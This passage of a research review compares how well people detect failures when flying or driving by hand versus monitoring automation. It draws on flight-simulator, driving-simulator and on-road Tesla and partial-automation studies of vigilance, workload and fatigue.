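Pilots noticed the engine failure just as quickly when monitoring the autopilot as when flying by hand, but they relied on different cues. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 saw the drop on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, 13 noticed the aircraft rolling or turning. Van den Eijkel and colleagues take this as a sign that automation left the pilots more attention for their instruments.

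No instrument clearly showed the ice, and pilots noticed it about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but the averages probably understate it because the aircraft began to stall after about 90 seconds, alerting anyone who had not yet noticed a problem and capping the detection times. The stall alerted eight pilots on autopilot and two flying by hand. Those two seem to have corrected for the ice without realizing it, as Wickens and Kessel's students may have adapted to a change without reporting it.

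With the autopilot on, the control column moved forward as the system compensated for the ice. The 13 pilots who had their hands on it noticed the problem about 23 seconds sooner, on average, than the 7 who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Still, the result suggests that people monitoring a machine can get some of the benefits of manual control if they can feel what it is doing. Some newer aircraft have controls that do not move with the autopilot.

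Failures that produce no movement are even harder to detect. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the wrong way.

These experiments compare monitoring with manual control well, but most involve little sustained watching. Wickens and Kessel's trials lasted two and a half minutes, with a change about every 30 seconds. A pilot who monitors a reliable system for hours has much more opportunity to stop checking it.

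### Automation complacency

Researchers began to study automation complacency in the laboratory in the early 1990s, after accident reports had mentioned it. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants do three tasks, shown on one screen, that resembled parts of a pilot's job. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

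For some people, the automation corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions that the automation missed. When engine monitoring was the only task, people detected these malfunctions very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

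Gawron reports that, in the same line of research, people who did the engine task manually detected 70% of malfunctions, while those who supervised the automation detected less than 40% of the malfunctions it missed. Pilots supervising the automation did better than other participants but still detected fewer than 60%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that people detect a smaller share of malfunctions under automation, but it does not isolate the effect of watching. A manual operator has to deal with every malfunction, while someone supervising a system that is 88% reliable has to catch only the one in eight or so that it leaves uncorrected. Detection also falls in ordinary vigilance tasks when signals are rarer. The difference is still a consequence of automation, but part of it may come from the rarity of failures rather than the lack of control.

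In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three tasks, another monitored only the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three tasks were worse at catching the single automation failure than at catching malfunctions under manual control, and they were more likely to catch it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The simple vigilance group showed the same decline, but Molloy and Parasuraman found no decline in people who monitored the complex engine display alone.

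Resource theory doesn't easily explain that last result, because a complex display should use up attention at least as fast as a simple one. More likely, the complex display was interesting enough to hold people's attention when nothing competed with it. But each participant had only one failure to detect or miss, so the experiment provides little evidence about how any individual's attention changed.

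### Taking over, and watching other people's decisions

Operators must also respond to a failure once they catch it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied this response in a car navigation task in which an expert system could help people choose a route. The five conditions ranged from fully manual choice to full automation. When the expert system failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions on their own.

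Endsley and Kiris also questioned people about the situation during the task. Those using full automation had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what the facts meant. This differs from a vigilance decrement, because a person can look at all the right information and still be unprepared to act on it. Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem mainly to the change from actively making decisions to passively receiving them. A later failure of attention could add to the delay, but is not needed to explain it.

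Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) compared active control with passive monitoring among air traffic controllers. Their interest was "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their distance from one another, leaving controllers to watch for conflicts. In heavy traffic, controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored than when they directed the aircraft themselves.

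This supports the case for active control among experienced professionals, and in a task that involves no steering. Planning the traffic probably helps, because a controller who has just told a pilot to climb already knows where that aircraft should be in a minute. When pilots choose their own routes, she has to work out their intentions from the screen. Proprioception cannot explain the benefit, because a controller gets no information about the aircraft through her hands.

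### Pilots' thoughts and long, quiet shifts

Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied what people do with the attention that automation frees. In a 2014 study, they had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator at two levels of automation and interrupted them from time to time to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%.

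That leaves about a fifth of thoughts unrelated to the flight at either level of automation. More automation therefore gave pilots more time to plan without making them daydream noticeably more. Off-task thoughts depended more on how the flight was going, making up 21% of thoughts when it was going to plan and 7% when the pilots were having trouble. They peaked at 25% when the pilots were not interacting with the automation. This pattern is reasonable if problems are obvious when they occur, but less so if the pilot's job is to notice subtle ones.

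Casner and Schooler (2015) observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring. The pilots' performance did not get worse as the watch went on, contrary to what Mackworth's clock would suggest. Many misses came after another task had interrupted the monitoring. When nothing interrupted them, the pilots let their minds wander a lot. They often saved this for moments when it would do no harm, but when no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things.

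Unlike Mackworth's observers, the pilots knew when many of the events they were monitoring were due and could plan their attention around them. Someone watching for an automation failure doesn't know when it will happen, so the lack of a decline in this study may not apply to them.

Mary Cummings and her colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They spent almost half the time distracted, and became less able to stay focused as the session went on.

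The distraction did not always hurt their performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best, because he returned his attention to the vehicles often enough to help when needed. The study had no group that controlled the vehicles by hand, so it does not show how the quiet role compares with manual control. It does show that time spent looking at a display is a poor measure of how well a person supervises the vehicles.

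### Do missed failures show complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point more generally in 2000. A person with several tasks cannot look at everything at once, so he has to sample each display from time to time. Even someone who samples as well as possible will miss some failures, because they occur while he is looking elsewhere. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers therefore cannot infer complacency from misses alone, but need to show that a person checked less often than he should have.

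Suppose a malfunction stays on the gauges for ten seconds and an operator looks at them every 25 seconds. He will catch 40% of malfunctions even if he notices every one that is showing when he looks. Gawron reports a detection rate close to this under automation.

Whether the operator should look at the automated system more often depends on how likely a look is to find a malfunction. The 1993 experiment had 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. When the automation corrected 14 of them, two were left to catch, so with malfunctions that last ten seconds, a look at a random moment would find one about 3% of the time. When it corrected nine, seven were left, and a look would find one about 12% of the time. A look at the more reliable system is therefore less than a third as likely to find a malfunction, while the tracking and fuel tasks need just as much attention as before.

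This account also explains some results that are hard for resource theory to explain. People caught nearly everything when monitoring was their only task, because looking at the gauges took no time away from other tasks. When they had three tasks and the automation failed only once, 20 minutes without a failure gave them good reason to check less, so they could miss the failure without being tired.

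The sampling account fits the simple vigilance task less well. People in that group had nothing else on the screen to watch, yet their detection still fell over the session. One could say, as opportunity cost theory does, that they were also sampling their own thoughts, but then the argument is no longer about a sensible division of work between displays.

Constant and variable automation corrected the same share of malfunctions on average, so an optimal observer who treated every period alike would have checked both equally often. Supporters of the idea of complacency can also make this point in reply, but it is only partly convincing, because people whose automation had recently become less reliable had good reason to keep checking it.

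The best reply is to measure checking directly, as J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey did in 2008. People supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis and counted how many of them people checked. People checked fewer than they needed to, and this finding meets Moray and Inagaki's standard more closely than a count of misses does. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more.

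That training effect suggests that people could have checked more but did not expect it to be worthwhile. Complacency therefore occurs in at least some settings, but it is a poor measure of whether watching exhausts attention. The misses in the three-task experiments are better evidence of how people divide their attention than of how much they have left.

### Brief returns to manual control

If people check too little because they expect no failures, giving them the task back for a while might help. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, describe this kind of adaptive automation as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks, such as reliance on the system and difficulty returning to manual control.

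In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the idea with the same kind of three-task simulation. The engine task switched to manual control for ten minutes and then back to automation. The switch to manual came at a preset time in a model-based version, and only if a person had been detecting too few failures in a performance-based version. Both versions improved monitoring. According to van den Eijkel, research on such switching shows faster detection both during the manual period and after automation resumes.

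Performance also improved after automation resumed, when people were monitoring the engine again. A simple version of resource theory would predict this only if doing the engine task by hand demanded less than supervising it, which seems unlikely when people had two other manual tasks. The manual period may have reminded them how often malfunctions occur, or refreshed their sense of how the engine normally behaves, as steering seems to have done for Kessel and Wickens's monitors.

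The ten minutes of manual work may also have helped by interrupting the monitoring, like the break that restored detection on Mackworth's clock. A fair test would compare it with ten minutes of rest or of some unrelated activity. If all three helped equally, an ordinary break would provide the same benefit, although only manual work would also give the operator practice for when the automation fails.

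## Driving simulators: watching the car against steering it

The flight and tracking experiments closely compared watching with steering, but usually for only a few minutes at a time. In a driving simulator, researchers can make the comparison over 40 minutes or an hour, which is long enough for detection to decline. One person steers past hazards on a simulated road, another passes the same hazards in a car that steers itself, and both press a button when they see a hazard.

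### Hazards the car cannot detect

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people watched for road hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. By the end, they detected about 30% fewer hazards than at the start and reacted more slowly. They rated the work as demanding and distressing, and found it hard to stay engaged. Even a brief look away could mean missing a hazard, since *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hazardous car was visible for only 0.2 seconds.

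The same team then made the monitoring harder. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes the experiment, in which 60 licensed drivers passed vehicles stopped at intersections. Some had stopped safely, while others stuck out into the driver's lane, a hazard that the automation could not detect. Accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88% of the hazards.

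Mishler and Chen report that detection in this experiment was worse when vehicles appeared more often and when drivers were less certain where a hazard would be. They take this as a sign that overload causes the decline. But a harder task lowers detection from the start, so a steeper decline is better evidence for overload. Mishler and Chen do cite the experiment as one in which heavier demands produced larger declines. DeLucia suggested that people may instead become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving. That explanation fits less well here, because the drivers' only job was to catch hazards that the car could not detect.

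Neither experiment had a group that steered. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton added one in a third experiment, published online in 2022 and in print in 2024. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports that people in this experiment drove either manually or with partial automation. Both groups pressed a button for vehicles that had stopped unsafely in their lane and ignored those that had stopped safely. Performance declined more steeply under automation.

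Published accounts of the manual group differ. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the share of hazards detected fell in both groups, but only the people using automation lost sensitivity and made more false alarms over time. Eddine and colleagues write that the manual drivers' performance did not change. In both accounts, sensitivity held up better among people who were steering.

Growing caution can't explain the extra false alarms, because a more cautious driver makes fewer of them. Lapses of attention could explain them if drivers sometimes guess during a lapse. Suppose a driver normally catches 90% of hazards and raises false alarms for 5% of safe cars. Later she stops paying attention for a fifth of the drive and presses the button for 30% of the cars that pass during those lapses. Her hit rate falls to 78% and her false-alarm rate doubles to 10%. Her measured sensitivity drops from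 2.93 to about 2.05, lower than if she had stopped responding during the lapses.

The two groups' overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ, even though the manual drivers had to steer as well as look for hazards. Detection worsened faster among the drivers whose cars steered for them. In the simplest version of resource theory, a faster decline comes from a more demanding task, so these drivers should have rated their task as more demanding than the manual drivers did. The result is easier to explain if attention drifts without the prompts that steering provides, since a person may not notice that drift or count it as work.

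If a driver's ability to spot hazards can deteriorate without the work feeling any harder, she can't rely on her sense of effort to decide when to take a break. A manufacturer that tests a system by asking drivers how demanding it was could also miss the problem. Still, two tasks with equal total workload ratings can involve different kinds of demand.

### Sleepier drivers who still catch the hazards

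Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people steer a car for an hour and watch an automated one for an hour, in varying order. The road was dark, and the car traveled at a fixed 80 km/h. In the manual drive, a gust of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds, sometimes by more than a meter, and the driver had to correct for it. In the automated drive, the car corrected itself. White cars appeared at the roadside, one every four to six seconds, and people pressed a button for the 12 to 15% that stuck out into the lane.

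| Measure | Before driving | After or during steering | After or during watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reporting parked cars | – | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–20) | – | 8.16 | 6.98 |
| Sleepiness (1–7) | 2.61 | 4.29 | 4.71 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.23 | 3.03 |
| Distress (1–5) | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.64 |

Steering and watching both left people sleepier, less engaged and more distressed than before the drive. Workload was the only questionnaire measure that showed a statistically significant difference between the two, and people rated steering as more demanding.

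The difference was clearer in a standard measure of drowsiness based on eye closure, which was roughly two to three times as high when people were watching as when they were steering. It rose during both drives. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that people were drowsier under automation than they realized.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). They looked at alpha waves, which tend to increase when attention to the outside world lapses, and at theta waves, which increase with mental fatigue. Both were stronger under automation. EEG researchers express such differences in decibels, which convert to a ratio as follows:

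power ratio = 10^(difference in decibels ÷ 10)

The alpha difference measured with the standard EEG cap was 1.91 decibels, so alpha power was about 55% higher when people were watching. Some of this difference may duplicate the eye measure, because alpha waves also get stronger when people close their eyes. Beta waves were also stronger under automation, but they are harder to interpret. Scanlon and colleagues cite research linking them both to greater mental effort and to lower vigilance, which would explain the downsides of watching in opposite ways.

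Despite these signs of drowsiness, people caught almost every hazard. The cars stayed visible for 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in Greenlee's 2018 experiment, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Someone who closes her eyes for two seconds can easily miss a car that appears for 0.2 seconds, but will still see one that stays in view for 3.5. So Greenlee's task can detect short lapses that Scanlon's cannot.

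It is not obvious which task is closer to real driving. Drivers can usually see a stopped car on a straight road for several seconds, but they usually have less time to see a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Accuracy can also overstate performance, because a late response still counts as correct. Scanlon and colleagues put the usual range of response times at 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The parked cars came into view about 80 meters ahead, so a driver who responds after 2.5 seconds at 80 km/h has about 24 meters left.

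Response times in the experiment weakly support Greenlee's finding. For the first 20 minutes, people responded somewhat faster when watching the car than when steering it. Their responses while watching then slowed until they were about as fast as their responses while steering. The difference in trend just reached significance (p = 0.047), but no single ten-minute period showed a reliable difference. This pattern would make sense if automation first frees some attention and the driver then gradually stops giving that attention to the road.

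The manual drivers' steering also got worse over the hour. The car's typical distance from the center of the lane grew from 0.53 to 0.62 meters. The automated drive has no equivalent figure because the system kept the lane. A full comparison should count this decline against manual control, even though the manual drivers kept finding the hazards.

The higher workload rating for steering conflicts with the equal ratings in Greenlee's 2022 experiment. The difference could come from the design of the tasks, because the frequent gusts in Scanlon's study made steering harder and the long view of each car made watching easier. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* also found that people rated automated driving as less mentally demanding than manual driving, but it found no difference in sleepiness. Its drives were short, so people had less time to grow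 tired of watching.

Brooks (2024), in *Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle*, found no vigilance decrement in either manual or automated driving. In this pilot study, nine people drove a realistic simulator manually or with automation and pressed a button when they heard a tone above 500 hertz. The manual drivers were less accurate and more reluctant to respond, which suggests that steering took attention away from the tones.

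The study had nine participants and four five-minute drives, so it could have missed any decline that wasn't very large. The tones were also unrelated to the road, and a person watching an automated car can have more attention available for sounds without using it to look for hazards.

### Fatigue from wind and fatigue from automation

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, tested whether steering and watching tire people in different ways. They assigned 108 students to one of three drives. To produce active fatigue, they added wind gusts that required frequent steering and changes of speed. To produce passive fatigue, they gave the car full control and told the students to watch two red diamonds at the top of the screen. The students were to press the turn signal control if either diamond turned into an arrow, which would mean the automation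 had failed, but no failure occurred. The third group drove normally without wind.

Each drive lasted 10, 30 or 50 minutes, with 12 students for each combination of drive type and length. Each length had different students, so nobody had to stop partway through to fill in a questionnaire, which might have made them more alert.

Students in the wind group gave the highest workload ratings. They also felt distressed and overloaded, and they made more effort to cope. The students who watched the automation became much less engaged and no longer saw the drive as a challenge.

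In a second experiment, Saxby and colleagues gave 168 students the same kinds of drive and then tested how they handled an emergency. Only those who had watched the automation were slower to brake and steer, and they were more likely to crash. The students who had steered against the wind reported more strain but reacted normally.

This is some of the best evidence that monitoring can do more harm than hard manual work. The problem seems to have been slow reactions to the emergency, rather than drivers being out of practice at steering after a period of watching, because passive fatigue did not affect the researchers' separate measure of how well they controlled the car.

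Saxby and colleagues attribute the difference to how people manage effort. Someone under heavy demand can try harder for a while, which is unpleasant but protects performance. Someone with little to do may decide, without much thought, that the task needs less effort than it does. An earlier simulator study by Matthews and Desmond supports this explanation. Tired drivers made larger steering errors on straight roads but not on curves, where the need for effort was more obvious.

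But the passive drive was an extreme case. Students were watching for a warning symbol and had little need to look at the road, whereas drivers using partial automation have to judge the traffic. Having to do so may keep them more alert, and may also explain why monitoring felt undemanding in Saxby's experiments and demanding in Greenlee's, where people had to inspect one vehicle after another.

Körber and colleagues (2015) came closer to ordinary motorway driving in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a study at the Technical University of Munich. Twenty people monitored a partially automated car on a six-lane highway for 42.5 minutes. Their pupils shrank and their minds wandered, as Chong and Baldwin describe, and their blinking also changed during the drive. Their reaction times did not slow significantly.

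Körber and colleagues concluded that people can become fatigued without being actively engaged in a task. They left open whether such fatigue would affect responses to a critical event. Saxby's second experiment suggests that it can, at least after full automation. Körber's study had only 20 participants and no manual group, so it can't show whether driving the same dull road by hand would have been less tiring.

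### Asking drivers questions

Overload theories predict that a small extra task should hurt a person's monitoring, while underload theories predict that it should help. To test this, Mishler and Chen divided the 117 volunteers in their 45-minute simulated drive into three groups, all of which watched for cars crossing the centerline. One group only watched, the second also heard eight general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year, and the third heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour. People answered yes or no aloud, and no question coincided with a hazard.

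| Group | Hazards detected | Average number missed, out of 68 | NASA-TLX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 94.5% | 3.7 | 8.40 |
| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 1.4 | 7.41 |
| Questions about the road | 94.5% | 3.7 | 8.35 |

In the group given general-knowledge questions, detection declined early in the drive and then stayed level. In the other two groups, it kept falling until the third quarter. Responses slowed by similar amounts in all three groups, and people in every group finished the drive less engaged and more distressed than they began it. The differences in workload scores could have been due to chance.

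Neither kind of question made detection worse, though a pure overload theory predicts that both would. People who got the road questions did no better than people who got none, though a pure underload theory predicts that both kinds would help. Mishler and Chen had expected the road questions to help more because they were more engaging.

Mishler and Chen conclude that both problems are present. They argue that either kind of question makes the driver more alert, but a question about the road also makes him search the scene with his eyes, which he needs for spotting hazards. This interference cancels out the benefit of being more alert. General-knowledge questions use hearing and memory, so they make him more alert while interfering little with spotting hazards.

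This is plausible, but eight short questions in 45 minutes seem too few to cause much depletion. A simpler possibility is that people learned from the road questions to look in the wrong place. The signs and objects in those questions were all on the right side of the road, while the hazards came from the oncoming lane. Somebody who expects another question about a sign may keep checking the right-hand side long after answering the last one. Moving the objects to the left would test this.

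In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) studied 39 people who steered a simulated car that controlled its own speed. Drivers had to read electronic road signs, take over if a sign called for a lane change, and respond when the car ahead braked. When the car also read the signs aloud, drivers understood them better and stayed more vigilant.

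Those messages helped even though they were about driving. This suggests that the problem with Mishler and Chen's road questions was the visual search they required, not their subject. But Pi-Ruano's drivers were steering, so they were already less idle than Mishler and Chen's volunteers.

The gain from general-knowledge questions was between two and three hazards per person, which could matter a great deal if one of them were a head-on collision. The questions were rare, short and timed to avoid hazards, so the result does not mean that drivers should entertain themselves while the car drives. Phone calls have none of these safeguards, and Mishler and Chen cite a pooled analysis of manual driving which found that phone use impaired hazard detection.

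### Looking at the billboards

Drivers may also direct the attention that automation frees to other parts of the scene. Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive past billboards for well-known brands on a simulated highway, for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, then gave them a surprise memory test. People were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognize the logos when they had driven with automation on.

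The memory test matters because people can look at something without taking it in, and these drivers had processed the billboards well enough to remember them. They had attention available, which is evidence against the idea that watching the car used it all. Eddine and colleagues think that this shift toward the roadside could interfere with supervising the car. However, their experiment measured attention to billboards, not missed hazards, and a person who scans widely could also be quicker to notice a deer at the edge of the road.

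*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that, in simulator research from Macquarie University in Australia, people using automation recognized hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. They also overestimated how aware they were of the situation and how ready they were to respond. Scimex's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* adds that they traveled farther before reacting, both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its turn signal on, and to sudden ones, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a sign.

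The lead researcher, George Nasser, attributes this to growing trust in the car, which leads drivers to monitor it less. The slow reactions to foreseeable hazards fit his explanation, because drivers can prepare for these hazards only if they are watching the traffic for cues such as turn signals.

### What a simulator leaves out

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, questioned whether research on driver vigilance studies the same thing Mackworth did. They used the most-cited vigilance papers of each decade to compile 18 features of the classic situation, such as rare signals among frequent non-signals, a long task and working alone. They looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driving. On average, only 36% of the features were clearly present in tasks that were part of normal driving, compared with 64% in tasks that researchers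 had added to the driving, such as pressing a button at a signal.

Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the driving tasks overlap little with the classic vigilance decrement, but their figures suggest that poor reporting is a large part of the reason. For the normal driving tasks, 36% of the features of the classic situation were present, 18% were clearly absent, and 46% were not specified. About two thirds of the specified features therefore matched, compared with about three quarters for the added tasks, so the gap between the two kinds of task is much smaller than it first appears. Still, only 21% of the normal driving tasks had a stated signal rate, and without one it is hard to tell whether a driver had anything to detect.

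Greenlee's experiments largely avoid this criticism because they have defined hazards, defined non-hazards and a long watch, but they look less like driving. Scanlon's version of the task, for example, produced roughly 85 to 110 hazards an hour. At the failure rate that McWilliams and Ward cite for one highly automated vehicle, a driver would have to step in about once every 200 minutes at highway speed. Hazards in the simulator were therefore around 300 times as frequent. This probably keeps people more alert than a reliable car would, but judging a vehicle every few seconds may also tire them in a way that an open road does not.

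Simulators also leave out the danger. When a manual driver in Scanlon's experiment hit a parked car, the computer played a crash sound and put the car back in the middle of the lane. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, pressing the space bar sounded a horn, and missing a hazard had no physical consequence. People who know they could die may watch more carefully, so simulators could exaggerate how badly drivers monitor.

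The lack of danger in a simulator could also distort the comparison with manual control. The moving road constantly prompts a person who is steering, even when a crash can't hurt him. On a real road, fear of a crash may be one of the main things holding the attention of someone who is only watching. If so, removing that fear would reduce the watcher's attention more than the driver's and make automation look worse than it is.

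Other differences, though, tend to make drivers less vigilant on real roads than in these experiments. Participants know that researchers are observing them, and they have usually just practiced spotting the hazard in question. They use the automation for an hour or less, whereas an owner may use it for months without seeing it fail and come to trust it far more. Saxby and colleagues also took away students' phones and watches before the drive. A driver on a real road has a phone within reach and plenty of time to pick it up during a quiet hour in an automated car.

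## Measurements on real roads and the pooled comparison

Researchers cannot ethically make a car fail in real traffic, as they can in a simulator, to test whether the driver notices, so road studies rarely count missed hazards. Most compare manual and automated driving using response times on the DRT, workload ratings, heart rate or brain activity. These measures address how much capacity watching takes and how hard it feels, but not how well people catch failures.

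### A Tesla on Dutch motorways

In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019), 16 people drove a Tesla Model S by hand and with Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. Eight were Tesla owners who had used Autopilot extensively, and eight had never used driving automation. Everyone drove in both modes on the busy Amsterdam ring road, where cars keep joining and leaving, and on a straight, quiet motorway between Almere and Lelystad.

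Each of the four drives lasted about ten minutes. In the second half, the driver also did the DRT, with tones as the signals. After each drive he filled in a version of the NASA-TLX that simply averages the six scales.

| Road and drivers | Response time, automation | Response time, manual | Workload rating (0–100), automation | Workload rating (0–100), manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, owners | 548 ms | 491 ms | 24 | 48 |
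| Busy, newcomers | 532 ms | 460 ms | 43 | 43 |
| Quiet, owners | 379 ms | 386 ms | 10 | 32 |
| Quiet, newcomers | 451 ms | 420 ms | 25 | 30 |

Drivers responded 38 milliseconds more slowly on average when the car was driving itself. In busy traffic, the owners rated automated driving as half as demanding as manual driving, yet they took 57 milliseconds longer to respond. The newcomers also responded more slowly, but they rated the two modes as about equally demanding.

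According to the international standard for the DRT, ordinary manual driving slows people's responses by about 52 milliseconds compared with doing the DRT alone. In busy traffic, automation added another 64 milliseconds. On the quiet road it added only 13, with a standard error of 16, so there may have been no real difference.

Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate the load of watching. They suggest that automation may make driving more demanding in a way that experienced users do not notice. They also suggest that it may instead reduce the demands by less than people think, while drivers devote more attention to watching than they freed by giving up the steering. If so, the slow responses reflect how much attention these drivers chose to give, which could be more than the job required. The researchers had repeatedly told them to stay attentive, and a safety instructor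 sat beside them.

Stapel and colleagues do not think underload explains the result, although bored drivers also react slowly. Drivers did not report being sleepier with automation, and if they had been fighting off drowsiness, their ratings of effort or mental demand should have risen. The drives were short, and responses did not slow over time. The delay was also larger in busy traffic, where boredom is least likely.

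The point about traffic is the most persuasive, although the difference between the two roads was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The sleepiness ratings are weaker evidence, because drivers can become inattentive without feeling sleepy.

Stapel and colleagues also doubt that Young and Stanton's theory of shrinking capacity can fully account for the delay. Suppose manual driving takes 60 of a driver's 100 units of capacity and watching takes 40. Watching would leave less spare capacity than manual driving only if the driver's total capacity fell below 80. Under the theory, however, spare capacity still grows when demand falls, just by less than one would expect.

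After equipment problems, response times were available for only six owners and eight newcomers, and one of the owners was the study's safety instructor, who had already watched eight other people take part. Each person drove in both modes, so the comparison between automated and manual driving is fairly sensitive even with so few people, but the comparison between owners and newcomers is much less secure. The researchers recruited the owners through a Tesla forum, so some of them may have rated Autopilot well because they liked the car.

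### The opposite reading on an emptier road

A year earlier, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues had reported a much larger delay in *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* and given the opposite explanation. Twenty-two people drove a Tesla along 63 miles of Interstate 80 in Utah in one mode and back in the other. That stretch carries only about 9,000 vehicles a day. Every five minutes a small motor on the driver's arm vibrated, and the driver responded by pressing a switch attached to one finger against the steering wheel.

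Drivers took 1,068 milliseconds to respond with Autopilot and 879 without it. With Autopilot, their heart rate was also about three beats per minute lower, and the intervals between beats varied more. High mental demand usually raises heart rate and makes the beats more regular, so Biondi and colleagues concluded that the drivers were under-aroused. Videos showed some of them yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open.

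The heart measurements make underload more plausible here than in the Dutch study, but they came from only 12 of the 22 drivers. A person who stops steering also moves less, which could slow the heart slightly whatever his state of mind. Hand position could also have lengthened the response times, because a driver who had taken his left hand off the wheel may have needed to put it back before he could press the switch. Drivers did not report more mind-wandering with Autopilot, although Biondi and colleagues suggest that underload had made them poor judges of their own state.

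Both readings could be right for the roads studied. Stapel's drivers spent ten minutes at a time with the automation, half of them in dense traffic, whereas the Utah drivers spent most of an hour on an almost empty interstate.

The timing of the signals may matter too. Biondi and colleagues spaced theirs five minutes apart to avoid disturbing natural changes in arousal, while Stapel's drivers heard about 14 tones a minute. If an occasional quiz question can keep people more engaged, as Mishler and Chen found, a tone every few seconds may too. The standard DRT could then hide some of the underload that researchers use it to detect.

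### Seventy-one drivers and four cars

Larger road studies have found smaller differences. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested 71 people aged 21 to 64 who were new to partial automation. The participants drove a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo on two interstates in Utah, with about 20 minutes of manual driving and 20 minutes of automated driving on each road. Heart rate, heart rate variability and DRT response times did not differ significantly between the two modes for either younger or older drivers.

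Lohani and colleagues report average response times for two age groups in each of the four cars, and people responded more slowly with automation in seven of the eight comparisons. The mean delay was only about 14 milliseconds, close to the 13 that Stapel and colleagues found on their quiet road.

Lohani and colleagues describe their results as extreme evidence for no difference, based on Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models account for the same data. The model without automation accounted for the data between 2,500 and 5,000 times better than the model with it. But the model with automation also allowed the effect of automation to vary by age group, by car and by every combination of the two. Including effects that turn out to be absent lowers a model's Bayes factor, so the model with automation can do much worse even if automation slows everyone a little. The test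 is good evidence against a complicated pattern of effects but weak evidence against a small, uniform delay.

In *This is your brain on autopilot*, McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity in what appear to be the same 71 drivers and also found no significant change with automation. They measured theta waves at the front of the head as a sign of mental workload, and alpha waves further back as a sign of visual engagement. Both were stronger under automation in the simulator study by Scanlon and colleagues, but its hour-long drives gave fatigue more time to build up.

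Averages over a whole drive can hide a change within it. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues divided the time into eight periods and found that performance on the detection task declined faster with automation than without. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to the design of the cars' displays and controls.

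That study also had 71 drivers and used the same four models of car, so it probably analyzes the same drives as Lohani's. If so, the two analyses gave different results for the effect of time. Lohani and colleagues left time out of their models because it explained no significant variation in their results. The evidence for the steeper decline is therefore weaker than it would be if separate groups of drivers had shown it.

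Performance can still decline faster with automation when the average response time is the same as in manual driving, if people respond faster with automation at first and more slowly later. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes two simulator studies that each show part of this pattern. In one, people using automation responded faster than manual drivers during the first ten minutes. In the other, they responded more slowly after 40 minutes. Scanlon's drivers showed a similar trend, so a short road test could end before the decline appears.

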